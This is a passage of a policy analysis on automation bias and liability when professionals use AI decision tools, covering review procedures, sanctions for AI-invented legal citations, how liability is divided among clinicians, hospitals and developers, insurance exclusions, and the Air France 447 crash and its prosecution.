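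In screening, the rule can turn into box-ticking that is hard to detect. Cancer is so rare that a radiologist who typed "normal" for every mammogram without looking would be right more than 99% of the time, so a hospital could not catch her by checking her overall accuracy. It would have to check her first answers on known cancers, or notice that she was entering her answers within a second or two.

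Recording a doctor's first answer can also encourage defensive overriding. If she writes "no fracture", the software marks a fracture and she changes her mind, the record will show that she abandoned her own judgement. If the software is wrong, a lawyer can use that against her, so keeping her first answer may feel safer. Lerner and Tetlock's point about people who have already committed themselves suggests the same risk. Letting doctors mark the first answer as provisional, with a rough level of confidence, would make it easier to change. Keeping the first answer out of disciplinary cases, unless someone falsified it, should help more.

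### Requiring written reasons

Drug-alert software often prompts doctors for a written reason when they override a warning. Requiring reasons only for overrides makes following the tool the easy option. If a reason takes two minutes and agreement takes one click, a tired doctor has a motive to agree. A rule meant to prevent automation bias should therefore also require reasons for following the tool. But requiring them for every decision, at two minutes each, would take 33 hours per 1,000 decisions and produce many entries consisting only of "agree with AI".

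Recording the doctor's first judgement avoids this problem, because she then needs to give reasons only when that judgement differs from the tool's output, whichever one she finally chooses. The table continues the earlier example, in which the tool is wrong in 6% of cases, and staff follow 60% of its wrong advice and reject 3% of its right advice. It assumes that staff working without the tool are right 90% of the time, that their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, and that they never abandon a first judgement the tool agrees with.

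| First judgement | Tool | Cases per 1,000 | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 846 | 846 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 54 | 24 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 94 | 66 | 28 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The doctor and the tool disagree in 148 cases, which contain 58 of the 64 errors. Writing reasons for those cases takes about five hours. This requirement also treats both answers equally, since the doctor has to write reasons whether she keeps her own answer or adopts the tool's. People and software often fail on the same hard cases, so the assumption that their mistakes are unrelated is too optimistic. The more often they fail together, the more errors fall into the last row, where nobody would have to give reasons.

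Professionals can also sincerely give wrong reasons. When Mosier and colleagues asked the pilots in their study how they had reached their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. A paragraph about "the overall clinical picture" would not reveal such a mistake. A better form requires one fact that somebody else can check, such as the position of the fracture on the image or the blood result that contradicts the tool. This also makes it harder to paste the same text every time, though a doctor can still use a language model to generate plausible reasons in bulk.

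A doctor who has to justify her decision may protect herself by choosing the answer that is easier to defend. "The software found nothing" may look like a better reason in writing than "something about the shadow bothered me", even if the doctor who was bothered is right. Forms should therefore let doctors give uncertainty as a reason and ask for another opinion, instead of making them argue for an answer they doubt.

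### Reviewing a sample

These two records are of little use unless somebody reads them. Reviewing every case would mean doing the work twice, so a deployer has to take a sample, but a purely random sample would spend most of the reviewer's effort on correct decisions. In the example, only about one agreement in 26 is a shared error. Among the 96 cases in which staff gave up their own first judgement for the tool's, 30 are errors, or nearly one in three. A reviewer who starts with those 96 cases finds errors about eight times as often, and can use a small random sample of the remaining cases to check for errors that the person and the tool both make.

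At ten minutes each, reviewing all 96 would take 16 hours per 1,000 decisions, and reviewing a quarter of them would take four hours. Staff should know that a reviewer may pick any decision, but not which one, because accountability is then most likely to change how they decide. The reviewer should not know how the case turned out, because people judge the same decision more harshly when they know it ended badly. Knowing the outcome would turn process accountability into outcome accountability.

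Reviews become a formality when the reviewer sees the tool's answer and agrees with it too, or when a department counts completed reviews but ignores their findings. Criticising only people who followed wrong advice encourages professionals to override the tool to protect themselves. A simple precaution is to review both overrides and agreements, and to report needless overrides as prominently as mistaken agreements.

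No trial has compared these instruments in ordinary professional work. Recording a first judgement has the best experimental support and makes the other two cheaper, so a regulator with a limited budget should start with that.

### What sanctions have done about invented citations

Many legislators and courts prefer the simpler approach of leaving the working method to the professional and punishing bad results. Lawyers' use of language models has tested this approach on a large scale. A model can invent a court case that looks genuine, and a lawyer who cites it has usually not looked it up. Conditions for deterrence are nearly ideal because looking up a case takes minutes, the opposing side has a strong reason to check, and a fake is easy to prove.

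The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a suit against an airline in which two lawyers and their firm filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. A New York federal judge ruled on the matter on 22 June 2023 (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026), fining the lawyers and the firm $5,000 and ordering them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the false opinions. The case became known around the world. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, admits that he had expected the story to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake.

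The standard count of court decisions about invented material comes from Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Willison found 116 cases there in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave an estimated 712 at the end of December, and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gave 1,545 on 4 June 2026. The database grew by about 80 cases a month between May and December 2025, and by about 160 a month from then until June 2026.

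English judges tried to stop the same trend in June 2025 with *Ayinde*, a High Court ruling on two cases. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his own client's research and cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, referral to the police. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports on a narrower search of published judgments from 2026, which found at least 25 cases with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute relied on a ruling that an AI had invented.

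These totals do not prove that sanctions fail to deter lawyers. Far more people use AI than in 2023, so the share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases may have fallen while the number rose. Courts have also become better at spotting invented cases. Above all, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, found that people representing themselves, not lawyers, account for most of the US cases. They have no licence to lose, and many have probably never heard of *Mata*.

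Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 284 Canadian decisions about misuse of AI by 4 November 2026. In 230 of them, somebody had cited cases that did not exist. People without a lawyer accounted for 83% of the decisions examined, which leaves roughly 50 for everyone else. Courts issued warnings in 42% of cases, recorded no sanction in 35% and imposed severe sanctions in 23%. Critics of relying on sanctions alone can't fairly count all 284 decisions as failures of deterrence, because few of the people involved had any reason to expect serious punishment.

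The lawyers who continued after a warning are stronger evidence. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. When the court ordered him to explain himself, his reply contained another false citation, and he then submitted another brief with one more. He had run the first brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. The judge found bad faith. In February 2026 she entered judgment against his client because of his failure to check, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

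Other penalties have risen too. A Canadian lawyer had to pay Ontario's regulator $31,150 in costs. According to an expert in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026), this was the highest such award by any Canadian court or tribunal. Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026) reports that the court barred a Romanian lawyer from representing people before it for two years. It also mentions a foreign lawyer in the UK who lost his registration after citing invented cases in his own disciplinary defence.

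Institutions that punish these errors have also made them. Legal Cheek reports that England's Crown Prosecution Service apologised for citing fake case law in the High Court. In Mississippi, a federal judge issued an order with an invented citation and declarations from fictitious people after a law clerk used AI. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an appeals court reassigned the case in October 2026. An Oklahoma judge admitted that one of his orders cited two cases that ChatGPT had invented. Fear of punishment evidently does not make people check output that they do not think needs checking.

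Answers from specialist legal tools also need to be checked. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found errors of this kind in 17% to 33% of answers from leading research tools that retrieve real documents.

The judges in *Ayinde* recognised that written guidance was not enough. They told the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms to take practical measures, and warned that the court would ask at future hearings whether they had. That moves some accountability to the people who control how the work is done.

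Courts can also require proof of checking. UNC Law Library mentions an amendment to one set of US court rules that requires anyone filing a document to verify that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. But people can easily sign such a statement without checking. US lawyers already vouch for their filings by signing them, and Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes one who let other people use his login to file papers he had neither written nor reviewed. Demanding copies of the cases would be little better, because the lawyers in *Mata* responded to such an order by filing opinions that ChatGPT had written. A link from each citation to the case in an official database would be harder to fake, and the court's filing system could test the links before accepting the document. Someone would still have to read each case to check whether it supports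 the argument.

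## Dividing liability between clinician, hospital and developer

When a doctor follows wrong advice from a decision tool, a patient may need compensation for a lifelong injury. By contrast, a lawyer who cites an invented case mostly wastes other people's time and money, and a fine can be enough. After a medical injury, the doctor, the hospital and the tool's developer may each argue that one of the others should pay. How the law divides liability among them also affects which of them tries hardest to prevent further injuries.

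Most claims against doctors are for negligence. The patient has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused the injury. Courts rely on medical experts to tell them what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done. The same test applies whether the doctor follows a tool's wrong advice or overrules the tool, so neither choice by itself determines whether the doctor was negligent.

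### When the law rewards ignoring a good tool

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how existing US malpractice law would probably treat AI advice. Suppose a tool recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The standard dose is 900 mg every three weeks, but the tool sometimes recommends 4,500 mg. The doctor can give either dose, but only one will help this patient.

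| The tool recommends | The advice is | The doctor | The patient | Is the doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Right | Follows it | Does well | No |
| Standard dose | Right | Rejects it | Is harmed | Yes |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Follows it | Is harmed | No |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Rejects it | Does well | No |
| Higher dose | Right | Follows it | Does well | No |
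| Higher dose | Right | Rejects it | Is harmed | No |
| Higher dose | Wrong | Follows it | Is harmed | Yes |
| Higher dose | Wrong | Rejects it | Does well | No |

A patient who does well has no claim. When a patient is harmed, the doctor is liable if she gave a higher dose than the standard one, whatever the tool advised. She is not liable if she gave the standard dose, even if the tool correctly recommended the higher dose and rejecting that advice caused the harm.

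Suppose the tool recommends the higher dose for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A doctor who always follows it harms ten patients and is probably liable to all ten, while a doctor who always ignores it harms 90 and is probably liable to none. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes Price and colleagues' conclusion that the safest legal use of medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes". Using a tool only for confirmation wastes much of its value when it is better than standard care.

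The standard of care can change as doctors change their practice. The same authors, quoted in HealthExec, predict that courts will accept AI advice as a defence for departing from standard care well before they punish doctors for rejecting it. US courts also tend to protect doctors who follow the practice of a respectable minority of their profession, which would shelter those slow to adopt AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, using medical AI is still not customary, and failing to use it is not yet negligent.

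The eight cases fit treatment better than diagnosis. When software wrongly marks a scan as clear, the radiologist has no "standard dose" to fall back on. The court asks whether a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, and the software's answer may affect how jurors judge that.

### How jurors judge the same choices

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether ordinary people share the law's preference for standard care. In March 2020, 2,060 US adults each read one version of the chemotherapy case in which the patient was harmed. They rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, and a higher rating meant less risk of liability. The researchers excluded about a third of the participants, nearly all for failing comprehension questions, which left 1,356.

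*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The study included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case.

| Advice and response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
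|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Higher dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Higher dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to doctors who rejected advice to give the standard dose, which is consistent with malpractice law. Under that law, rejecting advice to give the higher dose should protect the doctor, but the ratings do not support this. The Americans in 2020 thought it slightly more reasonable to accept such advice than to reject it, and the later groups saw no meaningful difference. If real juries think the same way, doctors have less reason to ignore a good tool than Price and colleagues feared.

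The patient was harmed in every version, so the tool was right whenever the doctor rejected its advice and wrong whenever she accepted it. Participants may therefore have blamed doctors for being wrong when a computer was right, rather than for rejecting advice. A real jury would have the same hindsight, since nobody sues over wrong advice that the doctor rejected. But real jurors also hear experts from both sides, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. The penalty for rejecting standard advice also fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023, so basing advice to doctors on its size is risky.

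For diagnosis, the main experiment is by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, whose results appear in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some heard nothing about AI, some heard that an AI had missed the problem too, and others heard that the AI had found it. Some also received figures on how often the AI was wrong. The results for the brain bleed, which AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* says 652 people judged, were:

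| What the jurors heard | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

With about 130 people in each group, the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance, but the rise to nearly 75% is much too large to be chance. The radiologist missed the same bleed in each version, but was in far more legal danger when software had caught it. Bernstein thinks people usually assume AI is perfect, and that learning its error rates makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. But jurors may infer that a bleed was hard to see if software that rarely misses one missed it, which may explain the 33% better.

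These results give radiologists a reason to accept the software's alarms even when they think the alarms are false. A radiologist who dismisses a correct alarm could lose a lawsuit, whereas accepting a false one usually means another test, and few patients sue over that. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings on the stored images, so the evidence may be permanent. A court that allows the alarm as evidence should therefore also let the radiologist show how many such alarms are false.

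How radiologists work can also affect whether jurors think they met the standard of care. In a follow-up published in March 2026 and described by Penn State, nearly 75% of mock jurors thought a radiologist who read the scan once had fallen below that standard, but only 53% thought so of one who read it twice. (The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports a sample of 282.) A doctor who records her own opinion before seeing the tool's would have a similar defence. But the patient in the case was harmed either way, and a second reading isn't worth doing if it only improves a jury's opinion of the doctor.

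### When liability makes a check worthwhile

The effect of liability on a doctor's behaviour depends on what a check costs her and what it saves her. Let *p* again be the chance that the tool's advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, and *H* the average harm from an error that nobody catches. If the clinician has to pay a share *s* of that harm, and a check costs her *c* in time and effort, she gains by checking when

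*s* · *p* · *d* · *H* > *c*

Suppose the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, a check finds half of those errors, an uncaught error does $20,000 of harm on average, and a check costs $60. Each check then prevents 1% × 50% × $20,000 = $100 of harm on average.

| Clinician's share of liability | Cost of a check | What a check saves her | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $60 | $100 | Yes |
| Half | $60 | $50 | No |
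| All | $120 | $100 | No |
| Half | $120 | $50 | No |

Suppose a check costs a clinician $60 and prevents $100 of harm. She will check if she bears full liability, but not if she bears half, because skipping the check would then cost her only $50. Checking is worth the cost to her only if she bears at least 60% of the liability.

In the last two rows, the hospital has given the clinician so many patients that a check costs her $120, perhaps because she has to do it after her shift. Even 100% of the liability would not make her check. With that workload, skipping the check is sensible, because checking costs more than the harm it prevents. But the hospital chose the workload. If it could bring the cost of a check back down to $60 by spending less than $40 per case on staff, the total cost of errors, checks and staffing would fall. A hospital that pays no compensation has no financial reason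 to spend that money.

*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) advises hospitals to judge each tool by four similar factors: how likely it is to err, how likely someone is to catch the error, how much harm an uncaught error would do, and how likely the injured patient is to win compensation. The last factor lowers *s* considerably in practice. If only one in five patients with a good claim received compensation, a doctor with "full" liability would bear 20% of the harm. Insurance lowers *s* further, because the insurer pays most of what remains.

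A single error can cause far more than $20,000 in harm. Payments in US radiology claims averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. The average harm per uncaught error would be $20,000 if about one in 17 caused that much harm and the rest caused none. If every uncaught error caused that much, bearing a share of less than 4% of the liability would be enough to make a $60 check worth its cost.

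The formula also leaves out the harm done when a check leads the clinician to reject correct advice. Suppose she rejects 1% of the tool's correct advice because of checking, at an average harm of $5,000. That costs about $50 per case, which reduces the check's net benefit to about $50, less than its $60 cost. If she were liable only for accepting wrong advice, she would still have an incentive to check, because she would not pay for the harm from rejecting good advice.

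The formula's most serious weakness is that it treats every failure to check as a choice. Some students in the spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues looked at all the evidence without taking it in. They had already made the effort to check, so higher damages would not have given them a reason to act differently. Their lapse lowers *d* in the formula, and a better display or a shorter shift would raise *d* more than a larger penalty would.

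Incentives can reduce inattention. Skitka and colleagues found that students missed fewer unannounced events when they expected to justify their accuracy. But those students expected an interview soon after the session, whereas a malpractice claim may come years after the scan and usually never comes. The doctor also acts on her own estimate of *p*. If she thinks the tool is wrong in 0.5% of cases when it is actually wrong in 1%, she expects a check to save her only $50 and skips it even with full liability. Telling her which kinds of cases the tool gets wrong would cost less than a lawsuit and would let her concentrate her checks where *p* is high.

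### Who should pay

Making the clinician pay all damages gives her the strongest incentive to check the tool's output and gives the patient an obvious person to sue. Many clinicians accept this arrangement. Medical Economics (2025) reports that 18 surgeons from the US and the EU, interviewed in focus groups, generally thought ultimate responsibility remained theirs even when they used AI. But a surgeon cannot retrain the model or hire more colleagues. In *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) imagine a clinic that buys an accurate tool, reduces its doctors to approving the output, and then gives them more patients because approving is quick. The doctors have no time to disagree, yet they are liable for the errors. The paper borrows the term "liability sponge" for someone who absorbs blame that belongs partly to the hospital and the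 developer.

A hospital that pays all the compensation has more reason to balance the cost of checking against the cost of errors, because it also pays for staff time. In the example, it would spend $60 on a check to avoid $100 in compensation, but it would also count the cost of overloading its doctors. It can test its staff with seeded errors and negotiate with developers, which would be hard for one doctor to do. The main objection is that a hospital may respond with a policy requiring doctors to check everything, without giving them the time. Many US hospital doctors are also independent contractors, so the hospital is not automatically liable for their mistakes, and a small clinic may lack the staff to evaluate software.

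Developers are arguably best able to reduce *p*, the tool's error rate. Suppose a developer pays $20,000 for every uncaught error of a tool with a million uses a year, and clinicians catch half of the errors. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% would save the developer $50 million a year, which would pay for a lot of testing. No doctor or hospital has a financial incentive that large. But if the developer pays for every uncaught error, clinicians save no money by checking, and the price of the tool will include the cost of the errors they miss. A developer that pays mainly for missed tumours may also make its software raise more alarms, which would lead to unnecessary tests for healthy patients.

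Dividing liability gives each party some reason to take care. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% of respondents favoured sharing responsibility between radiologist and manufacturer, and 41% expected the radiologist to bear it. But each share may be too small to change anyone's behaviour. If clinician, hospital and developer each pay a third, a check might save the clinician only $33, and she will skip it if it costs her more than that. The arrangement can still work if the hospital makes checking easier. A display that puts the evidence beside the recommendation might reduce the cost of a check to $30, which would make a one-third share just enough. Courts would also have to decide how much each party was at fault in every case, which is slow and expensive.

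A no-fault fund compensates injured patients without anyone having to prove who was negligent. New Zealand already compensates many treatment injuries this way. Such a fund helps patients most when nobody can explain why a model produced a wrong answer. It also gives staff less reason to hide mistakes but, on its own, gives nobody a financial reason to prevent them. The fund could charge developers and hospitals more when their tools injure more patients, but it would need records of advice, decisions and outcomes that many hospitals don't keep.

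Legislators could instead create a safe harbour, a rule that protects clinicians from liability when they follow a tool that a regulator has validated. This would remove the reward that Price and colleagues identified for ignoring good advice. It suits tools whose errors clinicians cannot catch, because checking them would be wasteful. For other tools, it sets *s* to zero and encourages doctors to approve everything. Validation also measures average performance, but Mello and Guha point out that algorithms perform differently for different groups of patients. A narrower safe harbour could protect only clinicians who recorded their own judgement first and, if it differed from the tool's, gave a checkable reason for their final decision. It would have to lapse when the developer changed the model.

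Where a hospital employs its doctors, it is probably best for the hospital to compensate the patient and recover money from the developer if the tool was defective, while the doctor answers mainly for how she reached the decision. Compensation after plane crashes mostly works in a similar way, with the airline paying passengers. The argument for this arrangement is based on who controls workload and software, because no experiment has compared these rules in working hospitals.

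### Europe

The EU is shifting more liability to developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, so developers must compensate people injured by defective software even if they were not negligent. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), it adds duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume in some circumstances that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, including when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. A doctor's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer may seek a contribution from the doctor or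 hospital under national law.

A tool is still not defective merely because its advice was wrong. A fracture detector that performs as expected, with 99% accuracy, will misread one scan in 100. The patient would have a stronger case if the detector missed far more fractures in children than in adults and the manufacturer had not disclosed this. The largest uncertainty in the new law is how courts will decide when a statistical tool's errors amount to a defect.

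The European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive in 2022 because fault is hard to prove when AI is involved. It dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer reports that no successor is planned. Patients who sue a doctor or hospital for negligence therefore still depend on national rules. In Germany, those rules rely on an expert, such as the physicians in the study by Tacconelli and colleagues, who rated all four decisions as fairly reasonable.

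*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which says that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The doctors' regulator has also received referrals about misuse of AI. Sokol advises doctors who accept or reject a system's recommendation to record a reason beyond the fact that the system produced it.

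### The United States

US case law on injuries from medical AI is sparse. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, in medicine and elsewhere. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), a heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal". Physicians followed the result, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial, on the argument that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer themselves. But it dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence agreement left the final decision to physicians.

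That ruling lets a developer reduce its liability with a sentence in a contract, even if the physicians have no time to make a real decision. Other courts have allowed negligence claims against developers. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court upheld a claim that a confusing screen had led physicians to think they had scheduled a drug when they had not. Plaintiffs do better with a visible flaw like this than with a model's wrong output, because courts usually want them to identify the design defect that caused the error. Some courts have also been reluctant to treat software as a product.

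Federal approval can also block a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that the strictest form of device approval protects manufacturers from most state-law claims about safety. Nearly all medical AI has gone through a lighter process, which mainly requires a device to be equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had declined to give the same protection to the manufacturer of a device that went through this lighter process.

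Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence, and they can also be liable for their own. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the hospital was accused of harming patients by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. Hospitals can shift some of their liability by contract. Mello and Guha think it is a buyer's market, so hospitals can ask developers to pay for errors in a model's output while the hospital pays for misuse and poor deployment.

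The Federation of State Medical Boards took the position in 2024 that a doctor who uses AI remains responsible for the decision and should be able to give a rationale for following the AI's advice. State boards discipline doctors and don't compensate patients, but their views can influence what experts tell a court about the standard of care.

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in Congress on 12 June 2025, would make this division explicit. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025) gives the bill's purpose as establishing "immunity from civil liability for certain artificial intelligence developers". The immunity would cover errors that occur when learned professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, use the developer's AI in their work. Lummis says in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster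 Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that these professionals would keep the legal duty to verify the system's output.

To qualify for the immunity, developers would have to publish a model card (a public technical summary of the system) and a model specification before deployment and keep both current, according to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*. They could redact parts of the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits* adds that developers would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or finding a significant failure mode. The immunity would not cover reckless, wilful or fraudulent conduct.

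The case for the bill is that patients would give up claims they often struggle to win, while doctors would learn how their tools fail. Published error rates could also help a radiologist in court, if real jurors respond to them as the participants in Bernstein's study did. But the bill would set developers' liability at zero just as courts are starting to determine it, and hospitals can already demand much of this information when they buy. Once a developer had published its tool's weaknesses, correcting them would not save it any compensation. Professionals would bear a larger share of the liability without getting more time to check the tool's output.

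The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still lists it there. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Insurance and the exclusions of 2026

A division of liability works only if each party can pay what it owes. Doctors, hospitals and many developers rely on insurance to do so. In January 2026, clauses took effect that exclude losses from generative AI from a policy's cover. According to Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, these exclusions limit what a provider can pay to its own capital.

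Suppose a developer with $5 million of capital has promised to pay for errors in its model's output, and a faulty update injures 100 patients. At the average US radiology malpractice payment, the developer would owe about $34 million and could pay less than 15% of that. The hospitals might have to pay the rest. Such errors are also hard to insure, because one update can cause them in hundreds of hospitals on the same day, whereas doctors' mistakes are spread over many separate cases.

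Bauer argues that insurance exclusions could do damage that continues after they end. Some contracts require a payment larger than the actual loss if the human backup behind an AI service fails, and English courts may enforce such a term if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. In his model, if insurers withdraw enough cover for long enough, these terms become worthless, courts then see no interest to protect, and the terms stay unenforceable after cover returns. A brief exclusion has no lasting effect. The prediction is speculative because the model is calibrated rather than estimated from data, and Bauer knows of no court that has recognised this interest.

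Insurance can also help to prevent errors. A doctor whose insurer pays every claim and charges everyone the same premium saves almost nothing by checking the tool's output. Insurers would restore some of the incentive to check, before anyone was hurt, if they charged hospitals less for testing staff with deliberately planted errors or for giving them enough time per case. Some developers use insurance to show confidence in their product. Digital Diagnostics, which makes software that detects diabetic eye disease, has carried malpractice cover and accepted liability for injuries that the software causes.

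Mello and Guha suggest that hospitals write minimum insurance requirements into their contracts with developers. After the 2026 exclusions, a hospital should ask to see the developer's policy as well as the certificate, and check that it covers wrong output from the model the hospital is buying. The hospital should also check its own policies for the same exclusion, because if both sides' policies contain it, an injured patient would have a valid claim that nobody could pay in full.

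## Blame, liability and error reporting in aviation

After an injury in hospital, a single lawsuit often has to settle what the doctor should have decided, what went wrong and who pays. Aviation separates these questions. The captain has the final say during a flight, the airline compensates passengers largely regardless of fault, and safety investigators look for causes without assigning blame. Criminal prosecution complicates this separation. In 2026 French courts convicted two airlines and a manufacturer of manslaughter over crashes in which, according to investigators, the pilots had mishandled the aircraft.

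### Who decides, who pays and who investigates

US regulations make the captain directly responsible for the aircraft and give her final authority over its operation. In an emergency she may break any flight rule as far as the emergency requires. International standards contain a similar provision. The captain can therefore switch off an automatic system she distrusts without asking the airline, but she may lose her licence if she decides badly.

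The airline, not the pilot, normally compensates passengers. Under the Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty that covers most international flights, the airline is liable if an accident on board kills or injures a passenger. It can't avoid paying for the first 151,880 special drawing rights of the loss by proving that it was careful, though the passenger's own negligence can reduce this amount. That threshold has applied since the end of 2024 and is worth about $200,000 (special drawing rights are an International Monetary Fund unit). The airline must also pay for any loss above the threshold unless it proves that it and its staff were not negligent, or that somebody else was solely to blame.

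A family doesn't have to find out whether a pilot, a mechanic or the autopilot was at fault. The airline can try to recover money from the manufacturer, and the family can also sue the manufacturer under ordinary product liability law.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of civil aviation, makes prevention the sole purpose of a safety investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. Investigators can list a pilot's mistake among the causes without implying that the pilot deserved punishment, and witnesses have less to fear from talking to them. US law goes further and bars the parties to a damages suit from using the official accident report as evidence.

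None of this stops a state from prosecuting. In France, judges usually run a criminal investigation alongside the technical one after a fatal crash.

### What happened on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers took two years to recover the flight recorders. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, used them to reconstruct the flight's last minutes in its 2012 final report.

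The aircraft measured its speed with three pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. Ice crystals blocked them at 35,000 feet, in a storm area near the equator. The captain had just left for his scheduled rest, so two co-pilots were at the controls. The speed readings stopped agreeing, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight computers also turned off the protection that normally keeps an Airbus from stalling.

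The pilots only had to hold a known combination of nose angle and engine thrust for about a minute, until the readings came back. Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. None of the three ever identified the stall, and the co-pilot who was flying kept pulling back for most of the fall.

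Some of the automation made matters worse. The flight director disappeared and reappeared several times, and at times it displayed commands to raise the nose. The BEA thought the pilot might have followed these commands, which would be a commission error. The stall warning depended on a measurement that the computers rejected as invalid below 60 knots, so at very low speed the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again.

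The BEA listed the pilots' control movements and their failure to recognise the stall among the causes. It also found that the co-pilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, and that the cockpit did not clearly show them what had failed. It recommended such training, a study of whether to display the angle at which the wings meet the air, and a review of the logic behind the flight director and the stall warning.

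### From acquittal to conviction

The criminal case has lasted about 17 years. Investigating judges dismissed it in August 2019, and a higher panel revived it in May 2021 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). On 17 April 2023 the Paris criminal court acquitted Airbus and Air France. It thought they had been careless but found "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash (translated in Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). It did recognise their civil liability (Boursorama, *Crash du Rio-Paris*, 2026). The prosecutors had asked for the acquittal but appealed against it ten days later.

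After a second trial in autumn 2025, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026. It fined each the maximum of €225,000, but the two fines together come to less than €2,000 for each person who died.

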